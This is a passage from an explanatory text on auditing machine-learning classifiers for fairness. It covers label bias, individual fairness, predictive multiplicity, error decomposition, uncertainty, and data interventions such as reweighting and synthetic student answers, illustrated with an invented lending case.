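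The most accurate network, AKT, had the largest gap. It also learns how difficult each question is, and when the researchers removed this part, the gap and the accuracy fell to about the level of the other networks. AKT raised the overall AUC by about four points and widened the difference between the groups by only half a point, so poorer students almost certainly got better predictions from it too, though they gained less. Dang and colleagues' conclusion that the extra accuracy comes partly to the detriment of disadvantaged students is therefore misleading.

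The gaps between groups were much larger for some mathematical skills than overall. Among 195 skills with enough data, AKT's worst ABROCA was 0.122, more than five times its overall value of 0.023. But ABROCA can't be negative, so random variation in small samples pushes it up. When the researchers shuffled the group labels within each skill, the median was still 0.018, compared with 0.029 in the real data. After they corrected for the number of tests, 39 skills still had a significant gap. They call this an upper limit because they shuffled individual answers without accounting for the fact that many came from the same student. There is good evidence that the bias is much worse for some skills than on average, but the fivefold difference is probably an overestimate.

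The findings also depended on the cut-off mark. About 96% of the Open University results were above the official pass mark of 40, so the researchers used 70 instead. With that cut-off, the networks predicted women's results significantly less well than men's. With a cut-off of 60 the difference was not significant, and with 40 it was significant again and larger. An auditor who tried only one cut-off could have reported any of these findings. For 71% of the Eedi students, there was no record of whether they were poor, so the audit could not measure how well the networks worked for them.

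### When the test labels are wrong

Calculating any error rate requires assuming that the test labels are correct. Of the 100 traders with a record like Nadia's, 60 would repay, but the clerks record only 45 as having done so. A classifier that refuses all of them agrees with 55 of the recorded labels, while one that accepts them all agrees with 45. Given what the traders would really do, however, the first is right about 40 and the second about 60, so the test favours the worse classifier.

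The measured gap between groups can shrink while the real one grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied programs that outline things in pictures, and deliberately corrupted some of the labels. On one collection of faces, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the gap measured with the corrupted labels from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but increased the gap measured with the correct labels from 5.5 to 17.0. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect".

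Making a classifier satisfy a fairness measure doesn't help if the measure uses the same biased labels. According to *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), Blum and Stangl showed in 2019 that common fairness criteria, including equalized odds and calibration, can fail to correct label bias and can make results worse for most subgroups.

Auditors can sometimes produce better labels. Singh and Castillo needed to know which of about 17,500 people released from Catalan prisons had reoffended. Using new arrests would carry over any bias in policing, and even a return to prison can be misleading, since the sentence may be for a crime committed before the first one. The researchers turned the legal definition into a program, had specialists check samples of its output, and corrected the program until its results matched their judgments. The resulting labels are much better than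 arrests, although they still miss reoffenders who were never caught.

### Treating similar people alike

In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule for individuals that does not mention groups. A classifier should treat similar people similarly. If f(x) is the probability that it accepts a person x, and d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, the rule is

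|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of getting a loan may then differ by at most five percentage points. A lender with a strict threshold of 0.6 breaks this rule, because it accepts everyone with a score of 0.601 and no one with a score of 0.599. To follow the rule, the lender would have to decide partly at random near the threshold.

The difficult part is defining d, because somebody has to decide how much a year of employment counts compared with a missed payment. Much of the later research has tried to learn this measure from data or do without it. Another problem remains whatever weights are chosen, because in practice a developer calculates the distance from recorded features. Nadia looks the same on the lender's form as a trader who pays nobody, so the distance between them is zero and the rule requires the lender to treat them alike.

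In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) give the example of a bank that asks how long applicants have been in their current job. The answer may be a good predictor for most people, but it puts someone who has just moved to a better job at a disadvantage. They argue that fairness research has mostly examined a system's decisions and taken for granted the description of the person that goes into it.

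### The record and the person's own account

Elstner and Potthast first propose asking people to describe themselves in their own words and comparing each description with the system's record. The description would serve only to check the record, not to make the decision. They distinguish three types of mismatch.

- The description adds something. This may be a new fact, a new subject that the form doesn't cover, or more detail, such as "nurse" where the record has "skilled employee".
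- The description leaves out something in the record or is less specific. This matters less, since the system already has the information.
- The two contradict each other, as when a person writes "5 years" and the record has "more than 8 years". Somebody who knows the field then has to find out which is right.

The "representation fidelity" score counts only the additions. The name is confusing because a higher score means the record leaves out more. Nadia's rent and her savings club would each add one to her score.

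To try this out, the researchers used a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records from the 1970s. The records contain no personal statements, so the researchers had six language models each write five loan application letters per record, 30,000 in all. Two annotators marked up 47 of the letters. On average, a letter contained 22.2 additional pieces of information and 1.45 that were more specific, for a score of 23.65. It also left out about seven of the subjects on the form.

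One record describes a 21-year-old with an overdrawn account who wants to borrow 1,049 marks. Her letter explains that she overdrew the account to pay for a language course and needs the loan to equip a part-time bookkeeping business. A loan officer would probably want to know both facts, but neither is real. The researchers had told the models to invent plausible details, so the average of 23.65 mostly measures how much the models invented and doesn't show how much the form left out about the original applicants.

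The method also needs improvement. The annotators agreed fairly well on which labels applied to overlapping passages (an F1 score of 0.77) but poorly on the exact passages (0.34). An automatic comparison of the texts correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.48 at most. The score doesn't depend on whether a fact is true or relevant to the loan, so a talkative applicant would seem badly represented. Elstner and Potthast accept that no particular score counts as good, and suggest comparing systems or people with each other. A refused applicant would probably find a list of what the form left out more useful than the total.

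### How much of a person the features cover

The second proposal would influence which features a developer chooses in the first place. In *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) start by asking everyone in the training population which facts about them matter to the decision. A rare feature is hard to learn from, so the developer keeps only those that at least a share τ of people mention. Feature coverage then measures how much of a person's own list survives:

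coverage = (features on the person's list that the system uses) / (all features on the person's list)

Feature coverage differs from data coverage, which counts people. The paper formally defines feature coverage as the Jaccard index, which also falls with every feature the system uses that isn't on the person's list. But it reports the simple shares given by the formula above. For one person, the system used 20 of the 29 features on the list, and the paper gives a coverage of 0.69. Because the system has more than 200 features, the Jaccard index would have been below 0.1.

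The developer sets a minimum for average coverage, here 60%, and picks the τ that gives the most accurate predictions while keeping coverage above that minimum. Elstner and Potthast tested this on 400 invented people with 570 possible features. Group A made up about 60% of the people and group D about 5%. Some features were common to everyone, some were specific to one group, and 300 were rare individual ones. The typical person had 29 of the 570 features.

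| Minimum share of people (τ) | Features kept | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 539 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 68.8% |
| 2% | 236 | 91.8% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| 10% | 95 | 70.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% |
| 45% | 10 | 20.2% | 19.9% | 51.8% |

The procedure selected a threshold of 2%, at which the system kept 93.5% of the features that mattered to people in group A but only 70.8% for group D. The rates differ because a feature had to matter to at least eight people to be kept, which is about 3% of the 237 people in group A but 36% of the 22 in group D. The 60% minimum wouldn't necessarily have protected group D, because it applies to average coverage. A 10% threshold would still have met that minimum, even though coverage in the worst group would have been only 54%.

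The researchers then ran 100 new people through the system and labelled each one as well, partially or poorly represented. Only two were poorly represented, with coverage under 75%, and both belonged to group D. A person is meant to decide such cases, or at least look at them. Of the 100 new people, 79 had at least one feature that nobody in the training data had mentioned. If the same new feature kept appearing, that would be a reason to update the system.

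Since the data were artificial, the test shows that the calculation works, but not that it would help real applicants. The researchers built in the group-specific features that put group D at a disadvantage. Low coverage also didn't go with low accuracy. Accuracy was 73% for both group A and group D, and lowest, at 63%, for group B, which had the highest coverage. With only 22 people in group D, this proves little, but it is a reason not to treat coverage as a measure of correctness. People may list facts that don't predict repayment, or forget some that do, and those who express themselves well may produce better lists. A real lender would also have to store a lot of private information that it doesn't use now.

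### Training the model again

A simpler test for one person is to train the classifier several times and see whether that person's result changes. Developers make many choices that hardly affect overall accuracy, such as the random starting values or the exact selection of training records. The resulting models may make the same number of mistakes but misclassify different people. Two classifiers that each misclassify 10% of people can disagree on up to 20% of them. If each misclassifies 30%, as can happen with predictions of crime, they can disagree on up to 60%.

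Cooper and colleagues measured this by self-consistency, the probability that two models trained in the same way agree about a person. If a share q of the models accepts her, this is

q² + (1 − q)²

If 95% of the lender's possible models would accept Nadia, her self-consistency is about 0.9. If only 60% would, it is 0.52, close to the minimum of 0.5. Whether she gets the loan then depends largely on which model the lender happened to keep.

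*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small changes in training medical classifiers often altered the results for individual patients, although overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. Singh and Castillo found a milder problem in their prison data. Many models had similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups, but they agreed far more often than in the theoretical worst case. The severity therefore has to be measured for each system.

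Measures of group fairness can also vary between training runs. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research by Ganesh and colleagues, who found substantial variation from randomness alone. A company could therefore train many versions and publish the audit of the one that happened to look fairest.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that providers of high-risk systems in the European Union should search for equally accurate models and tell users in which cases those models give different results. They base this on the AI Act's provisions on accuracy for "specific persons". No court has tested that reading, and according to Galdón-Clavell, a change agreed in May 2026 postponed the deadline for high-risk systems to December 2027. But retraining to find such models works with any kind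 of model and requires no new information about the applicant, so it is much easier to adopt than either of the proposals by Elstner and Potthast.

If the training data contain only four traders, models trained from different random starting values all learn from the same four, and all of them may refuse Nadia. To find out how much her result depends on those people, the lender has to retrain on new samples drawn from the training records, or leave some of the traders out. A stable result can still be wrong, because retraining doesn't correct false labels or a form that leaves out her rent.

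## Finding out whether ignorance or error is the cause

An audit may find that a lender refuses too many market traders who would have repaid, but the lender then has to work out why. It could collect records from more traders, add questions to its form, change its model or correct its labels. Each remedy suits a different cause, and different causes can produce the same gap in error rates.

### Variance, bias and noise

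Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error into three parts. Imagine that the lender could train its classifier many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. Variance is the error that arises because the resulting models differ from each other. Bias is the error that arises because their average (or majority) prediction differs from the best prediction anyone could make from the recorded features. Noise is the error that even this best prediction would make. For group g,

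error_g = N_g + B_g + V_g

and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)|

Suppose 80% of traders with a particular record repay, and the scores they receive over many trainings average 70%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With squared error, the noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the bias is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.1² = 0.01, a total of 0.18. For yes-or-no decisions, the three parts must be weighted before they are added, because variance sometimes reduces error. If most of the models make the wrong choice about someone, a model that disagrees with them makes the right one.

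More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and only new features reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected errors for both only if it gets new information or adds bias or variance. Without new information, equalizing the errors therefore makes some people's predictions worse than they need to be.

The lender can estimate variance by retraining on resampled records. Bias and noise are hard to separate, because nobody knows the best possible prediction. But noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels out when the lender compares two models on the same people, and the difference in bias remains. To estimate the value of more data, Chen and colleagues fit a learning curve:

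error_g(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples from the group, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the first term and leaves δ unchanged.

### What more data would fix

Chen and colleagues tried this on the census income records used in several of the studies above. Their classifier missed 45% of the women and 39% of the men who earned more than $50,000. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3% of the lower-paid women and 11% of the lower-paid men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000 shrank the gap in false negative rates by 40%. But they estimated from fitted curves that unlimited data of the same kind would reduce the false negative gap only from about 6 points, its size with the full data, to about 4, and would leave the false positive gap at about 8.

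Part of the remaining difference was noise, estimated by one method at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. To find out which features might be missing, the researchers looked for kinds of people for whom the gap between men and women was unusually large. Among managers and executives, the classifier missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, though they did not test this. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) automates this kind of search by looking for people from two groups who have similar features but very different outcomes.

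In a second experiment, a classifier predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Counting records would therefore have been a poor way to guess which group had the highest error rate. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% between ethnic groups. More data narrowed the difference between some pairs of groups but not others.

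The third task was to predict ratings from the text of book reviews. The mean squared error was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women. Here the curves suggested that more reviews for the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

### Matching the parts to ignorance and error

Variance is a sign of ignorance, because the classifier has too few examples. Noise is also a sign of ignorance if a missing feature would separate the people who repay from those who don't. Some noise comes from bad luck, such as a sudden illness, that nobody could predict from an application form.

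Bias is usually a sign of error, as when the lender applied the salaried applicants' rule to traders in the middle score band. But it can come from ignorance, because regularisation pulls scores based on few examples towards the average.

None of the three parts measures false labels, and Chen and colleagues say they leave historical bias in labels outside the scope of their work. Suppose again that 60% of traders like Nadia repay, but the clerks record only 45% as having done so. The "best prediction" is then the best prediction of what the clerks wrote down. A classifier that always predicts 45% has no bias and no variance by this measure, and all of its error, about 0.25, counts as noise. The lender would conclude that it needs more features. If one branch made most of the mistakes, adding a column for the branch would even reduce the measured noise, because it would help the classifier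 predict the clerks' mistakes.

Shortcuts can go undetected in the same way. If paper forms were associated with default in both the training and the test data because of the same flood, a classifier that relies on them will appear to predict well. The lender would need test data from another town or year to notice the shortcut.

More analysis of the same records can't fully solve this problem. Jones and Glocker argue that one dataset can fit opposite causal explanations, so every method for measuring or reducing bias has to assume something about how the data arose. If hospital records show less disease in one group, its members may be healthier, or doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. Deciding between these explanations requires knowledge from outside the records.

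### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A related distinction concerns how sure a classifier can be about one person. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty, as *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines it, remains however much we learn about the model. A common way to estimate both is to train several models and compare their scores. If model m gives a person the score p_m and the average score is p̄, then

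p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

The first term on the right is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic one.

Suppose two applicants both have an average score of 60%. Every model gives the first applicant 60%, so the aleatoric part is 0.24 and the epistemic part is zero. Half the models give the second applicant 90% and the other half 30%, so the aleatoric part is 0.15 and the epistemic part is 0.09. More examples of similar people would probably help with the second applicant. For the first, the lender needs to ask for a new kind of information, because aleatoric uncertainty can't be reduced while the features stay the same.

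These estimates can be wrong in a way that hides error. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained several neural networks on artificial data that followed a curve with a difficult stretch. The networks' predictions for that stretch were all wrong in a similar way. Because the predictions agreed, the epistemic estimate was low, and because they missed the data points, the aleatoric estimate was high, although the true noise there was close to zero. Likewise, if every version of a lender's model makes the same error about traders, the lender may conclude that traders are unpredictable. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that epistemic estimates cannot include this kind of bias, but argues that well-calibrated ones can still be trusted locally.

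The choice of method for estimating uncertainty also matters. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) compared several methods on ten datasets. In the yes-or-no tasks, the more complicated methods based on groups of models, including the self-consistency measure described earlier, were neither stable under small changes in training nor well matched to the real variation in outcomes. Training one model to give good probabilities, p, and using p(1 − p) as the variance did better on both counts. But this simpler method gives only the total uncertainty, so it can't separate the two kinds.

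### Comparing uncertainty between groups

In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (2023), Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues propose comparing groups by their average uncertainty as well as their error rates. They divide one group's figure by the other's and treat a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2 as unfair. In two small artificial datasets, their classifier was about 95% accurate for each group. Yet in the first dataset, aleatoric uncertainty was 4.7 times as high for one group as for the other, and in the second, epistemic uncertainty was 2.75 times as high.

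On records of 6,172 criminal defendants, accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants (70% and 68%). Epistemic uncertainty was 1.55 times as high for Black defendants, although they were the larger group, and aleatoric uncertainty was 1.46 times as high. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute the higher uncertainty to an imbalance between positive and negative labels. But 52% of the Black defendants are recorded as having reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, so the labels for Black defendants were more balanced. Perhaps the scores for Black defendants were closer to the middle of the range, where small changes in a network move a score the most.

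For the census income data, the network's uncertainty estimates are a poor guide to what either group needs. Epistemic uncertainty was over 500 times as high for women as for men, but both values were almost zero. The aleatoric estimate was about 0.01 for both. If that estimate were accurate, the network would have been wrong about roughly 2% of people at most, but it was wrong about 13% of the women and 27% of the men.

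In a third test, a program was used to detect depression from YouTube videos. Using only the sound, it classified 63% of women and 75% of men correctly, and both kinds of uncertainty were about a third higher for women. The dataset's creators had cut long videos short, and those by depressed women were the longest, so lost information may explain this. But when the program used sound and pictures together, the accuracy gap was 14 points and the uncertainty was the same for both sexes.

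Kuzucu and colleagues also hope that their measures can reveal biased labels. That seems doubtful, because false labels can raise or lower aleatoric uncertainty. If clerks record a quarter of all repayments as defaults, the apparent uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.22 for a group that repays 90% of the time, but falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23, for a group that repays 50% of the time.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" differently, to describe the limits of fairness interventions. They calculate the best accuracy any classifier could reach under a fairness constraint, given unlimited data and computing power. Aleatoric discrimination is the limit the data impose even then. Epistemic discrimination is the gap between that limit and what a real classifier achieves under the constraint. Neither measures how unsure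 a classifier is about a person or shows whether ignorance or error caused a wrong score.

### Four tests

A lender can combine these ideas into four tests. The first is to plot the model's error on traders against the number of traders in the training data. The lender trains the model on increasingly large random subsets of traders, keeps everyone else's records unchanged, and repeats the training many times at each size.

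A test for the cause should plot the error as well as the gap between groups. Zhioua and Binkytė (2023), in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, kept 100 men in a training set and increased the number of women from 2 to 100. The gap widened on every measure except the AUC. The classifier also relied more on sex as the data became more balanced, so it had probably learned more about the difference in outcomes between men and women. In another test, with fewer than 20 people, variance was large enough to reverse the direction of the gap.

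A flat curve can also be misleading, because decisions may change abruptly, as they did at 500 traders in the example with three score bands. Plotting the squared error of the scores as well would show gradual changes that are not visible in the decisions.

Next, the lender should let the classifier use a different rule for traders. If that helps, the existing features probably mean something different for them, although occupation may also be standing in for a missing feature. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports this kind of check on American census data. Adding race or ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly all groups, but improved income predictions only slightly. Training a separate model for each group is a less reliable check, because each model has less data. When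 Chen and colleagues tried it, errors rose for both groups. The lender can then ask a few hundred traders new questions and see whether the answers distinguish people whose records were identical.

For the third test, annotators who understand how traders work relabel a random sample from both groups, without seeing the original labels or the scores. The sample should include the data used to set the threshold, because in the mammogram experiment by Stanley and colleagues, false labels in that data did most of the harm to the largest group. The test can't check outcomes for people the lender refused, since they have no repayments.

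Finally, the lender compares the classifier's confidence with its correctness by retraining it on resampled records and checking the scores against the corrected labels. Accuracy alone can miss a difference in confidence. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) gives the example of a language model that correctly linked "his" to a nurse, but with so little confidence that the answer was close to a guess.

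| Result | Likely cause | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The group's error is still falling as its sample grows | Too few examples | Ignorance |
| A new feature lowers the error | Missing feature | Ignorance |
| A separate rule for the group lowers the error | A rule that fits only the dominant group | Usually error |
| Annotators change many more labels in this group | False labels | Error |
| Scores vary widely between trainings | Too few examples | Ignorance |
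| Scores are stable but don't match the corrected labels | False labels or a false rule | Error |

High uncertainty alone doesn't identify the cause. *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) found that a medical model's uncertainty differed by 15.3% between types of hospital or clinic and by only 0.5% between the sexes. It describes high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the training data represent a patient poorly. But uncertainty was also 42.2% higher when a patient's own data were incomplete, and records from other patients would not fill those gaps.

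### An invented case

Suppose the lender tests its classifier on 200 traders. Of the 100 with regular deposits, 90 repay. Of the 100 with irregular deposits, 60 repay, but the clerks again record only 45. The lender accepts any kind of applicant with a recorded repayment rate above 50%, so it accepts the traders with regular deposits and refuses those with irregular deposits. According to the records, it is wrong about 10 + 45 = 55 traders, or 27.5%. The figure for salaried applicants is 15%.

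As the number of traders in the training data grows from 20 to 2,000, the true error rises from 32% to 35% because the wrongful refusals become more certain. The first test does not detect this harm, because the average error it gives falls only slightly, from 29% with 20 traders to 28% with 200 and 27.5% with 2,000.

For the second test, the lender allows a separate rule for traders and asks about rent and savings. Traders with irregular deposits have a recorded repayment rate between 43% and 47% whatever they answer, so no decision changes.

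Annotators then check the bank statements of the 200 traders and of 200 salaried borrowers. They find 15 false defaults among the traders and one among the salaried borrowers. The lender had therefore refused 60 of 150 creditworthy traders (40%), compared with 45 of 135 (33%) according to its records. The corrected repayment rate of 60% for traders with irregular deposits has a margin of error of about ten points, so the lender should check several hundred more of these traders before it changes its rule.

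When the lender retrains on new samples of 2,000 traders, the score for this group nearly always falls between 42% and 48%. It is stable and about 15 points too low, so the cause is error. With correct labels, the lender would accept these traders and misjudge 50 of the 200 (25%) instead of 70. The tests don't show how to reduce that further.

### When both causes act

The diagnosis is harder if the labels and the form are both flawed. Suppose another 100 traders have identical records, and half of them belong to a savings club. The clerks again record a quarter of the repayments as defaults.

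| | Really repay | Recorded as repaying |
|---|---|---|
| 50 club members | 32 (64%) | 24 (48%) |
| 50 others | 12 (24%) | 9 (18%) |
| All 100 | 44 (44%) | 33 (33%) |

The lender refuses all of these applicants because their recorded repayment rate is 33%. If it only corrects the labels, the rate rises to 44%. If it only adds a question about savings clubs, the recorded rate for members is 48%. In both cases it still refuses everyone. If it makes both repairs, it accepts the members, 32 good payers get loans, and the number of wrong decisions falls from 44 to 30. A lender that tried one repair at a time and looked only at decisions would conclude that neither problem mattered. It should also try the repairs together and compare the scores, which change with each repair.

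Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used artificial patient data for 16 diseases to test a program that diagnoses the cause of a classifier's problems. The program replaced suspicious features with typical values from another group to see how much the predictions changed. It also measured how often labels and predictions disagreed, and then named a single cause. When there was one cause or none, it was right in all 144 runs. When misleading features and false labels occurred together, it named the model as the cause in 21 of 48 runs and the labels in 27, so it missed at least one of the two causes every time.

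When the researchers gave the program the wrong features to examine, it reported no important disparity in 36 of 48 runs and wrongly identified the labels as the cause in the other 12. Nothing in the output indicated that anything had gone wrong. Even the perfect score depended on comparing each dataset with a matching one that had no problem, which a real hospital wouldn't have. The label check would also miss a very consistent mistake. If clerks recorded every trader as a defaulter, a classifier could predict the labels perfectly, and the check would find no disagreement. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing the features before the audit, justifying the choice from knowledge of the field, and publishing the list with the result.

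## Correcting the data

A lender that knows why it misjudges traders can collect more records, give the existing ones different weights, create artificial ones, add questions to its form or correct its labels. Collecting records, asking new questions and checking labels add new facts about people. Reweighting doesn't, and artificial records do only if the program that generates them has learned something that isn't in the lender's own data.

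### Collecting more examples

The lender first counts its records by group and estimates whether more records would help. To gather more from traders, it has to lend to some it would normally refuse, since only borrowers produce repayment records. If it lends to 200 of these traders and 60% repay, the other 80 default. The lender then retrains the classifier with the new records.

A group's error depends on how many records the group has and on how many there are in total. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model it as

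error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of records from group g and n is the total. The first term shrinks as the lender adds records from the group, and the second shrinks as it adds records from any group. The last term is the error that remains with unlimited data. The learning curve that Chen and colleagues fitted has no second term, so it leaves out what a classifier learns about one group from another. For example, a classifier can learn how debt affects repayment from salaried borrowers' records, but it can learn only from traders' records that traders repay more often at the same level of debt.

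Suppose p and q are both 0.5, σ² is 0.6, τ² is 2 and δ is 10%. With 100 traders among 10,000 records, the traders' error is 6% + 2% + 10% = 18%. Adding 300 traders lowers it to 15%, while adding 30,000 salaried borrowers lowers it only to 17%.

If groups differ only in size, the formula implies that a lender should collect extra records from small groups even if it cares only about its average error. A group's best share of the records is proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is its share of the population. With p at 0.5, traders who make up 10% of applicants should make up about 19% of the records.

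Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. It followed the broad trends, but many different parameter values fitted about equally well. They also tested whether a pilot sample could guide data collection. From 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy, they estimated which mix of the two genres in a new sample would give the lowest error for the worse-off genre. On average, these mixes did better than equal or proportional shares. But for a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilots.

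Alloula and colleagues also found such curves unstable and used straight lines instead. They advise against precise targets such as 35% women. Where a model represents the groups similarly, they suggest spending the money on more and better data in general. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also reports that unequal mixes can work well across groups. Its method for choosing the mix improved performance more efficiently than enforcing balance, though its estimates can be inaccurate when the data are noisy.

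### Records from somewhere else

Adding records for one group can raise the error rate for another, which the formula does not allow for. In the example with three score bands, adding enough traders nearly doubled the error rate for salaried applicants. Rolf and colleagues found a real case in a collection of skin images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out of the training data raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

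Developers often face this risk because they have used all the data from their own population and need to add data from another. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) reports a study of intensive care patients at 12 American hospitals. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 records from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and tested it on 400 patients from the first. On average, the best source of extra data raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, the median source raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

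Neither the number or share of Black patients in the added data nor their similarity to Black patients at the first hospital predicted the change in accuracy. Accuracy tended to rise when the added data brought the share of a group that the model predicted to be positive closer to the share that was actually positive. This is partly arithmetic, because if 20% of a group are positive and the model predicts 12%, at least 8% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. A hospital can't use this measure to decide which data to acquire, because calculating it requires training a model on each source and testing it on local patients.

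Chance probably explains some of the spread. At a hospital where 5% of patients are Black, a test set of 400 contains only about 20 Black patients, and picking the best and worst of many sources exaggerates chance differences. Still, the results give little support to the common advice to add whichever data contain the most people from the group.

### Small samples and skewed samples

A lender with 60 records in the right proportions has a different problem from one with 100,000 records and hardly any traders. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, define the two effects separately:

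sample size bias = gap with m records − gap with unlimited records

underrepresentation bias = gap with a skewed mix − gap with the population's mix

The gap is the difference between two groups on a measure such as the false negative rate. One test used a version of the census income data in which 90% of men and 10% of women had high incomes. Training on a small sample reduced the gap by up to 0.38 because the classifier had not yet learned to rely on sex. When both groups had the same rate of high incomes, sample size made almost no difference. A skewed mix of the two groups also reduced the gap when their outcomes were very unequal, but widened it when their outcomes were similar. A prototype with a small gap may therefore have a larger one later.

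The researchers also question whether collecting more data always helps. In their study, as in the 2023 experiment by Zhioua and Binkytė, adding women at random widened most of the gaps between the sexes. Adding only women with the positive outcome narrowed the gaps, so the researchers recommend balancing outcomes instead of just increasing a group's numbers.

Adding only records of borrowers who repaid is risky for a lender. Suppose 60 of its 100 traders repaid. If it adds 100 more who all repaid, the recorded rate rises to 80%, and the classifier will overstate traders' chances of repaying by about 20 points. Selective collection makes sense if the original records left out good payers, perhaps because the lender had refused them loans.

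Several of the experiments used artificially extreme outcomes, and the data collection experiment had at most 200 training records. A wider gap also doesn't prove that predictions for women got worse. The result is most useful as a warning about cases where two groups' recorded outcomes differ and the classifier can tell the groups apart.

### Reweighting and resampling

If the lender can't get more traders, it can make the ones it has count for more. A common weight is

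w_g = γ_g / α_g

where α_g is the group's share of the training records. If traders are 10% of applicants but 2% of the records, each trader's loss counts five times. Resampling has a similar effect. The lender either copies traders' records or discards some of the salaried borrowers'.

Weighting can correct a sample that is out of proportion, and heavier weights can give a group that needs a different rule more influence in training. But weighting gives the lender no new information about traders. If 80% of them repay, a sample of 20 gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, however heavily the lender weights each one. A sample of 100 would reduce it to 4 points. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting helped most when one group was almost absent. It had little effect on two of the five datasets and made predictions of book ratings worse.

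A method called reweighing also takes the labels into account. It gives every combination of group and label the weight

w = Pr(group) × Pr(label) / Pr(group and label)

so that all groups end up with the same weighted rate of positive labels. Suppose the records show that 712 of 900 salaried borrowers and 48 of 100 traders repaid. A trader who repaid gets a weight of 1.58 and one who defaulted gets 0.46, while the weights for salaried borrowers are 0.96 and 1.15. Both groups then have a repayment rate of 76%.

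Now suppose that 64 of the traders repaid, but the clerks recorded 16 of them as defaulters. The original labels put the traders' repayment rate 16 points too low. Reweighing puts it 12 points too high, because it gives both groups the same rate whether or not their true rates are equal.

Zhioua and colleagues found that reweighing did little to narrow gaps when the training set was small. With 1,000 records, reweighing worked well even when one group was almost absent, although they write in their recommendations that underrepresentation makes such methods ineffective.

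### Synthetic answers by English learners

Copying a few records many times can lead a classifier to memorise them, so some developers create new records instead. BRIDGE, which Wang and colleagues designed for automated scoring of the California science test, produces high-scoring answers in the style of students still learning English.

BRIDGE starts with an answer by an English learner and a top-scoring answer by another student. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, rewrites the content of the top-scoring answer in the English learner's style. Another program then estimates the probability that a real student wrote the result. If the probability is above 60%, BRIDGE adds the answer to the training data with the top score, without a human marking it.

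The experiment used five questions with about 200,000 answers each, but the researchers trained the program on only 1% of the training portion to imitate a smaller test. This left roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners per question. The researchers then added either 20 answers from BRIDGE, 20 real answers, 20 copies or 20 paraphrases, and ran each version ten times. The table shows, in percentage points, how much wider the gap in top scores between English learners and other students was when the program marked the answers than when people did.

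| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Wang and colleagues report significant improvements for questions 1 and 5, which they say had more bias to begin with. But question 4 had the largest excess gap, and BRIDGE slightly widened it. BRIDGE's results varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points between runs, so its lead over real answers on three questions is weak evidence that invented answers are better.

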